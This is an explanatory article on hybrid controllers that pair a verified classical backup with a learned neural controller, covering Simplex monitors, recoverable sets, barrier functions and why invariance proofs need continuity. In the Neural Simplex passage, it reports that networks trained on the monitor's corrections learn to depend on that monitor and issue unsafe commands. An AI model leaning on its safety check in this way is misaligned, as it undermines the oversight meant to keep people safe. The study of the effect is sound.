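# Hybrid controllers that pair a verified classical controller with a learned one, and what continuity contributes to their guarantees

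## What does the guarantee of a hybrid controller say?

A hybrid controller steers a physical machine with two control programs. The learned controller, typically a neural network trained on data or by trial and error, is in control most of the time, but nobody has proved how it will behave. The backup controller is an older kind of program, often a single formula, that is less capable but simple enough that engineers can prove what it does. When the machine comes close to a state it could not recover from, the backup replaces or corrects the learned commands. Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance because the assurance comes from a check during operation, not from a proof about the learned program. They have applied it to road vehicles, aircraft, walking robots and spacecraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) surveys the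 designs.

The plant is the machine being controlled. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment, such as position, speed and remaining fuel, and its input u is the commands it receives. A model of the plant is a rule for how the state changes, dx/dt = f(x, u). A feedback law k turns the measured state into a command, u = k(x). Substituting the law into the model gives dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), which has no free input. This is called the closed loop because the state determines the command and the command changes the state. The proofs in this field are about closed loops, because the same plant can be safe under one feedback law and unsafe under another. The proofs also have to respect the limits of the hardware. If a law calls for more braking than the brakes can deliver, a proof about that law doesn't apply to the vehicle.

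### Staying safe and reaching a target

A hybrid controller's "guarantee" can refer to either of two properties, safety or liveness. Safety means that bad things never happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this distinction to computer science. In control theory, safety corresponds to forward invariance, and the usual example of liveness is asymptotic stability.

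A set C of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for all later time. The set of all states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, which Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set, is rarely forward invariant. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall yet, but it will soon leave the set because it cannot avoid the crash. A safe set is a smaller set, inside the constraint set, that is forward invariant under the closed loop. The standard tool for proving this is a barrier function h, which is nonnegative exactly on the safe set and satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the set but prevents it from falling at the edge, where h = 0.

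A target state is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. Engineers prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy. The result often holds only for starting points in some region around the target, called the region of attraction.

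A cart on a straight rail shows how the two differ. Let p be its position in metres relative to a docking mark and v its velocity. The motor sets the cart's acceleration u directly, following the law u = −p − v, which pulls the cart towards the mark and resists its motion. For this closed loop, Hobbs and colleagues give the Lyapunov function V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v². When V is differentiated along a trajectory, the cross terms cancel and leave dV/dt = −0.2p² − 2v². This is negative unless the cart is at rest on the mark, so the cart converges to the mark from any starting position and velocity. Suppose the cart is released from rest one metre short of the mark, and there is a wall 10 cm beyond the mark. Without the wall, the cart would overshoot the mark by about 16 cm before turning back, so it hits the wall even though the stability theorem is correct.

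If the control law is instead u = −v, it only damps the motion. The sum p + v stays constant, and the cart coasts to a halt at the position equal to that sum. A cart that starts with p ≤ 0.1 and p + v ≤ 0.1 therefore never hits the wall, so the set of these states is forward invariant. However, a cart released from rest one metre short of the mark stays there, so it is safe but never docks.

The overshoot example depends on the wall having been placed without regard to V. Since V only falls, a trajectory can never leave a region of the form V ≤ c, and if such a region fits inside the constraint set, the Lyapunov function proves safety as well. Ames and colleagues explain that this approach is restrictive because every smaller region V ≤ c′ becomes invariant too, so the controller may never let V rise, even where a detour would be harmless. Barrier functions drop that requirement. Liu (2020),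 in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, calls the use of a Lyapunov function as a barrier function straightforward and proves a less obvious converse, that every robustly safe system has a barrier function in the form of a Lyapunov function, though one for the stability of a set and not for arrival at a chosen point. For systems that are both safe and asymptotically stable, Meng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, show that a single smooth Lyapunov function certifying both properties exists, though it still has to be found.

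### Why the learned half resists proof

The cart's stability proof took one line because its control law has two terms. Neural networks are attractive as controllers because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, with little enough computation to run on embedded hardware, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. However, it is generally not feasible to describe the resulting closed loop explicitly. Deciding whether such a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even when the network consists of one neuron, so no known algorithm stays fast as the problems grow. Particular cases can still be tractable, and Detailleur and colleagues find Lyapunov functions for some network-controlled systems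 by numerical optimisation.

Neural network verification has progressed unevenly, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as an open problem, in contrast to the "wide and successful" literature on traditionally designed systems. Much of that competition concerns the network by itself, for instance whether a small change to an image can alter its classification. Verification is harder when the network controls a plant in a closed loop. One common technique encloses all possible current states in a box, computes where the network and plant could take them in one time step, and encloses the result in a new box. Each new box is somewhat too large, and the excess carries into the next step. After enough steps, the box may overlap the unsafe region even though no real trajectory goes there.

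Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on twelve benchmark problems of this kind. Their own tool, CLIPPER, handled ten problems, and the next best tool handled eight. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose specification holds. None of the six tools handled the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, or a planar spacecraft docking problem with only four. The successful results cover a fixed horizon of at most 50 time steps, whereas forward invariance is a claim about all future time.

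A backup controller avoids most of this because its designers chose it so that they could prove it safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a controller that is less capable and less optimal but easier to analyse, such as emergency braking, a safe hover or restricted-speed operation. It does not have to perform the system's normal task well, or even perform it at all. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety proof does not get harder as the learned controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network.

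### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and the backup controller is full braking until standstill. From speed v the vehicle stops after v/5 seconds, and covers v²/10 metres in that time. The states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle off the wall, the recoverable set, are therefore those with

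d ≥ v²/10.

The vehicle needs 40 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 10 m at 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same problem with a braking limit of one unit, which makes the condition d ≥ v²/2.

To check invariance, let h = d − v²/10 be the margin. Under full braking, d falls at the rate v, and v²/10 falls at the rate (2v/10) × 5, which is also v. The margin therefore stays constant until the vehicle stops, so if it starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. A vehicle that begins braking at 20 m/s with 60 m to go stops 20 m from the wall. One that begins at the same speed with 30 m to go is in the constraint set but hits the wall at 10 m/s. No other controller could prevent the collision, because full braking is the most the plant can do, so in this example the recoverable set is also the largest safe set that any control law could achieve.

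The proof for the backup controller covers only safety. The controller brakes fully without aiming for a target, so where the vehicle stops depends on the margin. If the task is to park two metres from the wall, full braking will almost never accomplish it.

### What "verified" covers

In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements were right and whether the model resembles the real machine. Hobbs and colleagues keep this distinction. Calling the backup controller verified means that there is a theorem about a model of the system. In the braking example, the theorem would be roughly that if the vehicle slows by 5 m/s² from the instant of the command, the sensors report d and v exactly, and the wall does not move, then the vehicle stops short of the wall from every start with d ≥ v²/10.

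The guarantee depends on each of its assumptions. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the distance needed at 20 m/s is v²/6, about 67 m instead of 40. A delay of half a second before the brakes bite adds another 10 m in either case. After such a change, the original proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. One remedy is to prove the theorem for a family of models, such as every braking strength between 3 and 5 m/s². This yields the smaller set d ≥ v²/6 and a guarantee that still holds on the wet road. The guarantee still depends on assumptions, which, as Zheng and colleagues note, designers have to choose before the system operates in its environment.

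The hybrid controller inherits its guarantee from this theorem. Usually, the guarantee is that the closed loop stays in the safe set from every start in that set, whatever commands the learned controller issues, provided the model and its assumptions hold. This covers a network that is badly trained or even broken, but it doesn't ensure useful behaviour. A learned controller satisfies the guarantee even if it leaves the vehicle parked 60 m from the wall, or if the backup has to interrupt its manoeuvres every few seconds. Convergence to a target needs a separate argument. These limits support the view of Hobbs and colleagues that runtime assurance is not a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

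### Continuity as an assumption

Some of the assumptions concern the control law, not the road or the sensors. Ames and colleagues state two theorems, one that derives stability from a Lyapunov function and one that derives safety from a barrier function. Both assume that the controller is Lipschitz continuous.

A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. For a control law with one state variable, this means one can draw its graph without lifting the pen. The sign function is not continuous. It equals −1 for negative x, 0 at zero and +1 for positive x, so the commands for two states on opposite sides of zero differ by 2, however close the states are. Full braking has a similar jump, since the command is 5 m/s² at any positive speed and 0 at standstill, but this jump does no harm because the vehicle has already stopped.

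Lipschitz continuity also limits steepness. It requires a constant L such that |k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, so no line between two points on the graph is steeper than L. The local version allows a different L around each point. For example, x² has no single L for the whole line, but it has one on every bounded interval. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) uses √|x| to show that continuity is a weaker condition. The graph has no jump, but it becomes vertical at zero. Going from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.1, ten times the step, and going from 0 to 0.0001 changes it by 0.01, a hundred times the step, so no L is large enough. The difference matters because continuity of the closed loop ensures that a trajectory exists from each starting state, and local Lipschitz continuity also makes that trajectory unique.

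### Ways of combining the two controllers

The backup law and the learned law both produce a command for the same plant, so a designer has to choose how to combine the two commands into one. There are five common ways to do this, and the combined command can be discontinuous even where the backup law is continuous.

- **Switching:** a monitor passes the learned command through until recovery is about to become impossible, and then hands the whole command to the backup controller; this is the Simplex architecture.
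- **Filtering:** a safety filter replaces the learned command with the closest command that satisfies a safety condition, such as the barrier inequality above.
- **Blending:** the plant receives a weighted average of the two commands, with the weight moving to the backup as the state nears the edge of the safe set.
- **Bounded correction:** the classical law stays in charge throughout, and the network may add to its command only a term of limited size.
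- **Imitation:** engineers train a network to copy the classical law, often because the copy is cheaper to compute, and then try to carry the proof over by bounding the difference between the two.

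## How does a switch to a verified controller keep the system safe?

The Simplex architecture combines the two controllers by switching between them. Lui Sha's well-known 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes it as a system with a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

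The same idea works for software that sorts a list. A fast, unverified routine sorts the list, and a short test checks that the result is complete and in order. If the test fails, a slow but verified routine sorts the list again. A control command is harder to test because its safety depends on the state of the plant. Full acceleration is harmless 500 m from a wall but disastrous at 10 m. The test therefore has to check the state that the command would lead to, and it has to do so before the command reaches the plant, because a collision is irreversible.

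A Simplex system has three components. The learned controller reads the state and proposes a command. The backup controller computes its own command from the same state, and engineers have proved that it keeps the plant safe starting from any state in the recoverable set. At fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 s, the monitor selects which of the two commands the plant receives until the next interval. The system stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that the backup, the monitor and the plant model are correct.

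### The one-period check

The recoverable set R contains no unsafe state, and if the backup controls the plant for one period from any state in R, the plant ends the period in R. The monitor computes where the plant would be after one period of the learned command. If that state is in R, the monitor sends the learned command to the plant. If not, it sends the backup command for that period.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves safety by a short induction. Suppose the plant is in R at the start of some period. If the monitor passes the learned command, it has already computed that the next state is in R. If it selects the backup, the next state is in R because the backup never takes the plant out of R. Either way, the plant starts the next period in R, and the same argument applies. A plant that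 starts in R is therefore safe at every step, because it stays in R and R contains no unsafe state.

When a command can have several outcomes, for instance because of wind, the monitor in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) computes the set of all states that the plant could reach in one period, and passes the command only if the whole set lies inside R. The plant also has to stay safe between checks. Maderbacher and colleagues build their model so that it can never leave an unsafe state, which means that a violation in the middle of a period can still be detected at the end of the period.

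A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe can switch too late. Miller and colleagues show this with a plant of three states. The learned command leads from the first state to the second, which is safe, but from there both controllers lead to the third, which is not. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the horizon, a violation can become unavoidable before the monitor detects it. Suppose a monitor switches only when the learned controller would hit a wall within one second. A vehicle approaching at a steady 20 m/s triggers the switch 20 m from the wall, but full braking needs 40 m, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 m/s. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, Miller and colleagues often found scenarios in which monitors that tested for safety instead of recoverability allowed a violation.

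### The margin for one period

In the braking example, the vehicle is recoverable if d ≥ v²/10, which means 40 m at 20 m/s. Suppose that the monitor runs every 0.1 s and that the learned controller can accelerate at up to 5 m/s². If it accelerates fully for one period from 20 m/s, the vehicle covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 2.025 m and reaches 20.5 m/s. From that speed, full braking needs 20.5²/10 = 42.025 m. The monitor therefore has to stop this command whenever the vehicle is closer than

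2.025 + 42.025 = 44.05 m.

A monitor that switched controllers only at 40 m would act too late. At 41 m, the vehicle is still in the recoverable set, but after one more period of acceleration it has 38.975 m left and needs 42.025 m to stop. It would hit the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

At speed v, the limit is v²/10 + 0.2v + 0.05. The last two terms come from the length of the period. If the monitor ran only every half second, the limit at 20 m/s would rise to 61.25 m, leaving the learned controller 17 m less road.

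These figures assume the learned controller gives the worst possible command. A monitor that uses the actual command can be more permissive. At 20 m/s, it can let the vehicle coast for one more period from 42 m, and it never has to reject full braking in the recoverable set. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to build the check. The crudest is to shrink the recoverable set enough to cover any possible movement in one period, and to switch whenever the state is outside the smaller set. The other two use the proposed command to simulate one step if the model is deterministic, or to compute the set of reachable states if it isn't.

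### Why the learned controller need not be continuous

The monitor tests each of the learned controller's commands separately, so the induction does not require commands at neighbouring states to be similar. A network could command full acceleration at 50.00 m and full braking at 50.01 m without affecting the proof. The switch between controllers is also discontinuous. At 20 m/s, a vehicle whose network always accelerates receives +5 m/s² just above 44.05 m and −5 m/s² just below it. The proof still holds because the command can change only when a new period begins, so each controller acts for at least 0.1 s and the plant has an ordinary trajectory over that time. Continuous-time proofs have no such minimum period, and for them the continuity of the backup controller becomes important.

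The proof relies on computing two sets correctly rather than on continuity. One is the set of states that the plant can reach in one period, which depends on command limits, delays and disturbances. The other is the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can recover. If the monitor uses a recoverable set that is too large, it will pass commands that lead to states outside the true one. Physical damage can cause this error even if the set was originally correct. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics, so a Simplex design for the undamaged plant may no longer work.

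### Computing the recoverable set

For the vehicle, the recoverable set followed from the formula for braking distance, but most plants have no such formula. Maderbacher and colleagues note that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule, which leaves out the difficult part, constructing them. There are three main ways to do this.

The first uses a Lyapunov function V for the plant under the backup law, and takes a region V ≤ c inside the constraint set as the recoverable set. If V is quadratic, this region is an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions). For a linear plant with linear limits, engineers can find a suitable backup law and switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe such a design, in which a linear backup law gives a large stability region and the other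 controller may have any design as long as the plant stays inside that region.

An ellipse often leaves out states from which the backup law could recover. For example, suppose the cart from the previous section, with u = −p − v and V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v², must stay within 1 m of the docking mark and below 1 m/s. The largest region V ≤ c that satisfies both limits has c ≈ 1.09. A cart at rest one metre from the mark has V = 1.2, which is outside the region, but the backup law would bring it back within both limits, at a top speed of about 0.55 m/s. A monitor that used the ellipse would treat this state as unrecoverable.

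Barrier functions, the second option, can give regions that follow the shape of the problem more closely. The braking margin h = d − v²/10, for example, gives a region with a curved edge that no ellipse would match. Yang, Islam and colleagues find recoverable regions for plants that mix continuous motion with discrete changes of mode by using barrier certificates, which are proofs of safety built on such functions. Someone still has to find the function, but for plants with polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for Lyapunov or barrier functions automatically. Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high.

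The third option is reachability analysis, which needs no special function. Maderbacher and colleagues start from a set of initial states and compute every state the plant can reach under the backup law, until no new states appear. If the final set contains no unsafe state, it is a recoverable set. The computation may never finish, because its overestimates accumulate from step to step, as they do in neural network verification.

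To reduce this problem, Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small recoverable set and extend it while the plant runs. When the learned controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside the set, the program tries to prove that the backup could recover from the resulting states. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the set and allows the command. In simulations of a racing car on models of two Formula One tracks, the initial set took about 20 minutes to compute on a desktop computer, each extension took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. The program can also try to prove that the backup could recover from a larger area each time. In a test of 15,000 control cycles, this reduced the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but more of the attempted proofs failed, and the backup intervened 268 times instead of 123.

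Their method also covers some goals that are not simple safety conditions. In a model of two connected water tanks, whenever the level in the second tank falls below 0.12 m, it must return to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. An unverified controller that never opened the inlet could not violate this rule, because the backup took over at the last moment when the deadline could still be met. This works for goals with deadlines because a monitor can treat a missed deadline as unsafe. It does not work for a goal such as "the tank will fill eventually", because there is no moment at which the goal has failed. Deadlines can also apply to the recovery itself. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not account for how quickly the plant has to return to a safe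 course.

Even an exact recoverable set can make the monitor too cautious, because it reflects only what the backup can do. If the backup can only brake, the monitor will stop a vehicle from driving quickly towards a gap that the learned controller could have steered through. Miller and colleagues therefore train the switching rule by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the rule earns a reward for each step under the learned controller and a very large penalty for any unsafe state. They prove that if the highest achievable total reward is not negative, a rule that achieves it is safe. In most of their scenarios, the trained rule used the learned controller more than the standard monitors did, often by more than 50%, and it caused no safety violations. However, training may not find the best rule, so the evidence that a particular trained rule is safe comes from tests.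 The method also puts a neural network into the monitor, which is one of the parts that must be correct for the system to be safe.

### Returning control to the learned controller

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in charge after a switch until someone re-enables the other controller by hand. That is safe, but the vehicle may never finish its journey. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds a rule for returning control automatically and retrains the network so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake that caused the switch.

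The program retrains the network while the backup controls the plant. At each step, the network proposes a command, which the program uses only in a simulation of the next step. If the command would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set, the program records it with a large negative reward. Otherwise, the reward reflects how well the command served the task. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the network. These updates don't invalidate the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the network.

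The penalty matters because, without it, a network can learn to depend on the monitor that corrects its commands during training. Phan and colleagues used two reinforcement learning algorithms to train controllers for a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that must be balanced upright. In one version, the program replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained on the replacement. In the other, it trained on the unrecoverable command with a penalty. They then ran each network from 1,000 random starting states and ended a run at the first unrecoverable command. The networks trained on replacements gave such a command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties never did so in runs of 500 steps.

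Control returns to the network only in states where the forward check would pass. If it returned as soon as the check passed, the two controllers could alternate every few steps, and frequent switching can destabilise a plant even if each controller alone would keep it stable. Phan and colleagues use two stricter rules. The first returns control only if simulating the network for several steps triggers no new switch. The second requires the state to be some distance from the switching boundary. They used the second rule for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and control returns once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This gap guarantees at least four steps without another switch.

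The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456 and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting states each time:

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
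|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Gave an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the states where the network had failed. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which made the task easier. Even so, 8 runs in 1,000 included an unrecoverable command, so the network was still not safe enough to run without the monitor.

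Another experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup turns the pump off, since nothing in the system can counteract an overdose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The guarantee covers only dangerously low blood sugar, because turning off the pump can't bring down blood sugar that is too high.

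These 2019 experiments used small networks in simulation. They show that returning control to the network and retraining it are compatible with the Simplex proof, but they do not bound how much the network will improve.

### Dropping the verified backup

Simplex still needs a backup controller that has been proved safe, and some of the most capable planning methods have no such proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup can be another neural network, and it can even be faulty. It outputs a sequence of commands instead of a single one, and the monitor checks that sequence before relying on it.

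The monitor always stores one sequence that has passed the check. The sequence has to be permanently safe, which means that the plant stays safe if it carries out every command in order and then repeats the last one forever. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup adds further commands to it, which are meant to bring the plant to safety afterwards.
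3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence from the current state. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the old sequence.
4. The plant receives the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command from the list.

Suppose the vehicle is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the learned controller proposes full acceleration. The backup proposes one period of acceleration followed by full braking to a standstill. This sequence takes 44.05 m, so it passes, and the vehicle accelerates for 0.1 s. It now has 42.975 m left at 20.5 m/s. If the learned controller proposes acceleration again, the new sequence would take 46.175 m, so the monitor rejects it. The vehicle instead carries out the braking commands stored in the previous step and stops 0.95 m from the wall. The same would happen if the backup crashed or proposed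 an invalid sequence, because the braking commands are already stored.

The safety proof is again an induction, this time showing that the stored sequence is always permanently safe. The first sequence is permanently safe by assumption. At each later step, the monitor either keeps the remainder of a permanently safe sequence or replaces it with another that has passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the plant is safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as the check never accepts an unsafe sequence.

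Miller and colleagues are more cautious and classify the method as safe only if the set of all safe states is also a recoverable set for the backup. The theorem of Mehmood and colleagues doesn't need that condition, because it requires each sequence to be safe forever. The condition would be justified for a monitor that simulated only a few seconds and accepted any final state that was not yet unsafe.

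A finite simulation can prove that a system stays safe forever only if the simulated sequence ends in a way that can be shown to remain safe. A vehicle's sequence, for example, can end at a standstill. In a simulation with mobile robots, Mehmood and colleagues required the robots to finish at constant velocity on straight paths that do not cross. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence 10 times as twelve robots exchanged places across a circle. All of the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

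A harder test used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues applied the networks to groups of aircraft, although most analysis of ACAS Xu had covered only pairs. With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed two to come within 175 ft of each other. With the monitor and a required separation of 1,500 ft, the closest distance was 1,602 ft for three aircraft and 1,500.5 ft for fifteen. In a scenario with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 ft apart, while the monitored system let them pass 1,600 ft apart and diverted them much less from their direct routes.

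The aircraft check requires every pair of aircraft to be moving apart throughout the last several seconds of the sequence. Two aircraft that are moving apart at constant velocity will keep moving apart, so the argument holds exactly for straight and level flight. But the check also accepts roll angles of up to 15 degrees, so it relies on the aircraft levelling out afterwards.

### What the run-time check costs

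Mehmood and colleagues replace most of the proof work before operation with computation during operation. For seven robots with a combined 28 state variables, a check that allowed for sensor errors took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and one that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds, well within the 0.3 s control step. The checks were fast because the robots have linear dynamics and the commands in a stored sequence are fixed, so the monitor does not have to compute how a neural network would respond to each possible state along the way. However, fixed commands don't correct errors, so the set of possible positions grows with every step of the sequence.

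The aircraft were more demanding. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, but it would run at less than four times real time if a single processor had to simulate all fifteen in turn. In the two seconds between decisions, that processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight, whereas the aircraft started almost a minute from the centre of the circle. Separate processors would solve this problem, but the aircraft checks also assumed a deterministic model. Mehmood and colleagues considered reachability analysis intractable at the time for large nonlinear plants, so they could not simply add uncertainty to the fifteen-aircraft case, which has 240 state variables.

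If a check doesn't finish in time, the monitor abandons it and the plant safely continues with the stored sequence. This reduces performance, because the learned controller loses control even when its command was good. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

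The run-time check also removes the need for either controller to be continuous, because the plant receives a fixed list of commands whose outcome the monitor has already computed. The check still assumes that the plant's dynamics turn a small error in the measured state into only a small error in the predicted trajectory. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become more sensitive to noise as the backup trajectory gets longer. The check also requires a model that stays accurate until the stored commands have brought the plant to safety.

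## Why do invariance proofs need a continuous backup controller?

The Simplex proof advances one period at a time, with a fixed command in each period. In the theory of many other hybrid controllers, the command u = k(x) can change at every instant, and designers prove that the closed loop never leaves the safe set. Their proof must also establish that the closed-loop equation has a trajectory, and that no other trajectory from the same start behaves differently. The period-by-period argument does not have to prove these two facts separately.

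### Nagumo's theorem

Most of these proofs go back to a theorem that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in German in 1942. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, provide an English version. In plain words, a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, the velocity of the state points into the set or along its edge. In symbols, the condition is

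f(x) ∈ T_C(x) for every x on the boundary of C.

Here f(x) is the closed-loop velocity, and T_C(x) is the tangent cone. It contains the directions v for which a short step from x to x + sv ends in C or misses it by a distance negligible compared with s.

If a barrier function h describes the set, the condition becomes ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0, so h must not be decreasing at the boundary. This translation requires the gradient of h to be nonzero there. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, show why with h = x³ and dx/dt = −1. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and at its boundary dh/dt = −3x² = 0, so the inequality holds, but the state still leaves the set at unit speed.

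The theorem replaces a question about all future time with a check of velocities on the boundary. The version in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) requires each starting state to have exactly one trajectory, which must continue for all time. Two classical theorems help establish this. By Peano's theorem, a continuous f has at least one trajectory from each state, at least for a short time. By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a locally Lipschitz f has exactly one. Plant models are usually locally Lipschitz, so whether the closed loop is too depends on the control law.

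Nagumo's original theorem assumes only continuity and guarantees only that, from each state in the set, at least one trajectory stays in the set. Konda and colleagues call this weak positive invariance and reserve "positive invariance" for sets that no trajectory leaves. Weak invariance is a poor basis for a safety guarantee because the model does not determine which of several trajectories the plant will follow.

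### A continuous law that fails

Consider the plant dx/dt = u, a cart whose speed the controller sets directly, with x in metres and time in seconds. The safe set is x ≤ 0. The control law u = √|x| is continuous and gives u = 0 at the edge, so it satisfies the boundary condition.

A cart that starts at 0 can stay there forever, since x(t) = 0 solves the equation. But x(t) = t²/4 solves it too, because its speed is t/2 and √(t²/4) is also t/2. On this trajectory, the cart is one metre past the edge after two seconds. The cart can also stay at the edge for any length of time and then leave. Starting further inside the set does not prevent this, because a cart that starts at x = −1 reaches the edge after two seconds, and the same trajectories are possible from there.

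This matters in practice because a real cart is never at exactly 0. If it starts one micrometre past the edge, the equation has only one solution, x(t) = (0.001 + t/2)², and after two seconds the cart is 1.002 m past the edge. The Lipschitz law u = x also gives zero velocity at the edge, but under it the initial error would grow to only about seven micrometres in the same time. Because √|x| is infinitely steep at zero, making the initial error smaller barely delays the departure.

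Controllers that engineers might build can behave in the same way. Mestres and colleagues study control laws that solve an optimisation problem at every state, as many safety filters do. In one of their examples, a quadratic program with a smooth objective and smooth constraints produces a law that is continuous but not locally Lipschitz at the origin. They apply it to a plant with two state variables and the safe set x₂ ≤ 0. Although the boundary condition holds everywhere, only one of two trajectories they identify from the origin stays on the boundary, and the other leaves the set with x₂ = t²/8.

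### A verified law that acts only on the boundary

The second counterexample uses the same cart and safe set, but u = +1 for every x other than 0, and u = −1 at 0. The only boundary point is 0, and the velocity there points into the set. In this extreme hybrid controller, the learned controller always drives forward at 1 m/s, and the verified law, which backs away from the edge, takes over only on the boundary.

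This equation has no ordinary solution from 0. The cart would have to start by moving left, but everywhere to the left of 0 the law drives it right. Describing what such a system does requires a broader definition of a trajectory. Cortés explains that for switches, relays and friction, engineers use the definition introduced by the mathematician A. F. Filippov. It replaces the single velocity at x with a set of velocities, constructed as follows:

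1. Collect the velocities at all states within a small distance of x, leaving out any set of states that has zero volume.
2. Add all weighted averages of these velocities, together with their limits.
3. Shrink the distance to zero, and keep only the velocities that remain at every distance, whichever zero-volume set one leaves out.

A Filippov trajectory is a continuous curve (strictly, an absolutely continuous one) whose velocity belongs to this set at almost every moment.

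In the example, every state near 0 has velocity +1 except 0 itself. The Filippov construction ignores the velocity at 0 because a single point has zero length, so the only Filippov velocity there is +1. A cart that starts at x = −1 reaches the edge after one second and crosses it without slowing down. The verified command has the right direction, but it applies only at 0, where the cart spends no time.

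A digital controller would usually fail too. If it reads the position every 0.1 s and the cart starts at −0.95 m, successive readings near the edge are −0.05 m and +0.05 m, so it never reads exactly zero. The one-period check avoids this problem by testing the state that a command leads to. For continuous-time proofs, *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) addresses the problem by defining a controller as safe only if every Filippov trajectory that starts in the set stays there.

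Nagumo also proved that continuity is enough if the velocity points strictly inward at every boundary point. Continuity makes the velocity point inward at all states near each boundary point too, so no trajectory can cross the boundary. Each counterexample fails only one of these two conditions. The square-root law has zero velocity at the edge, and the second law isn't continuous.

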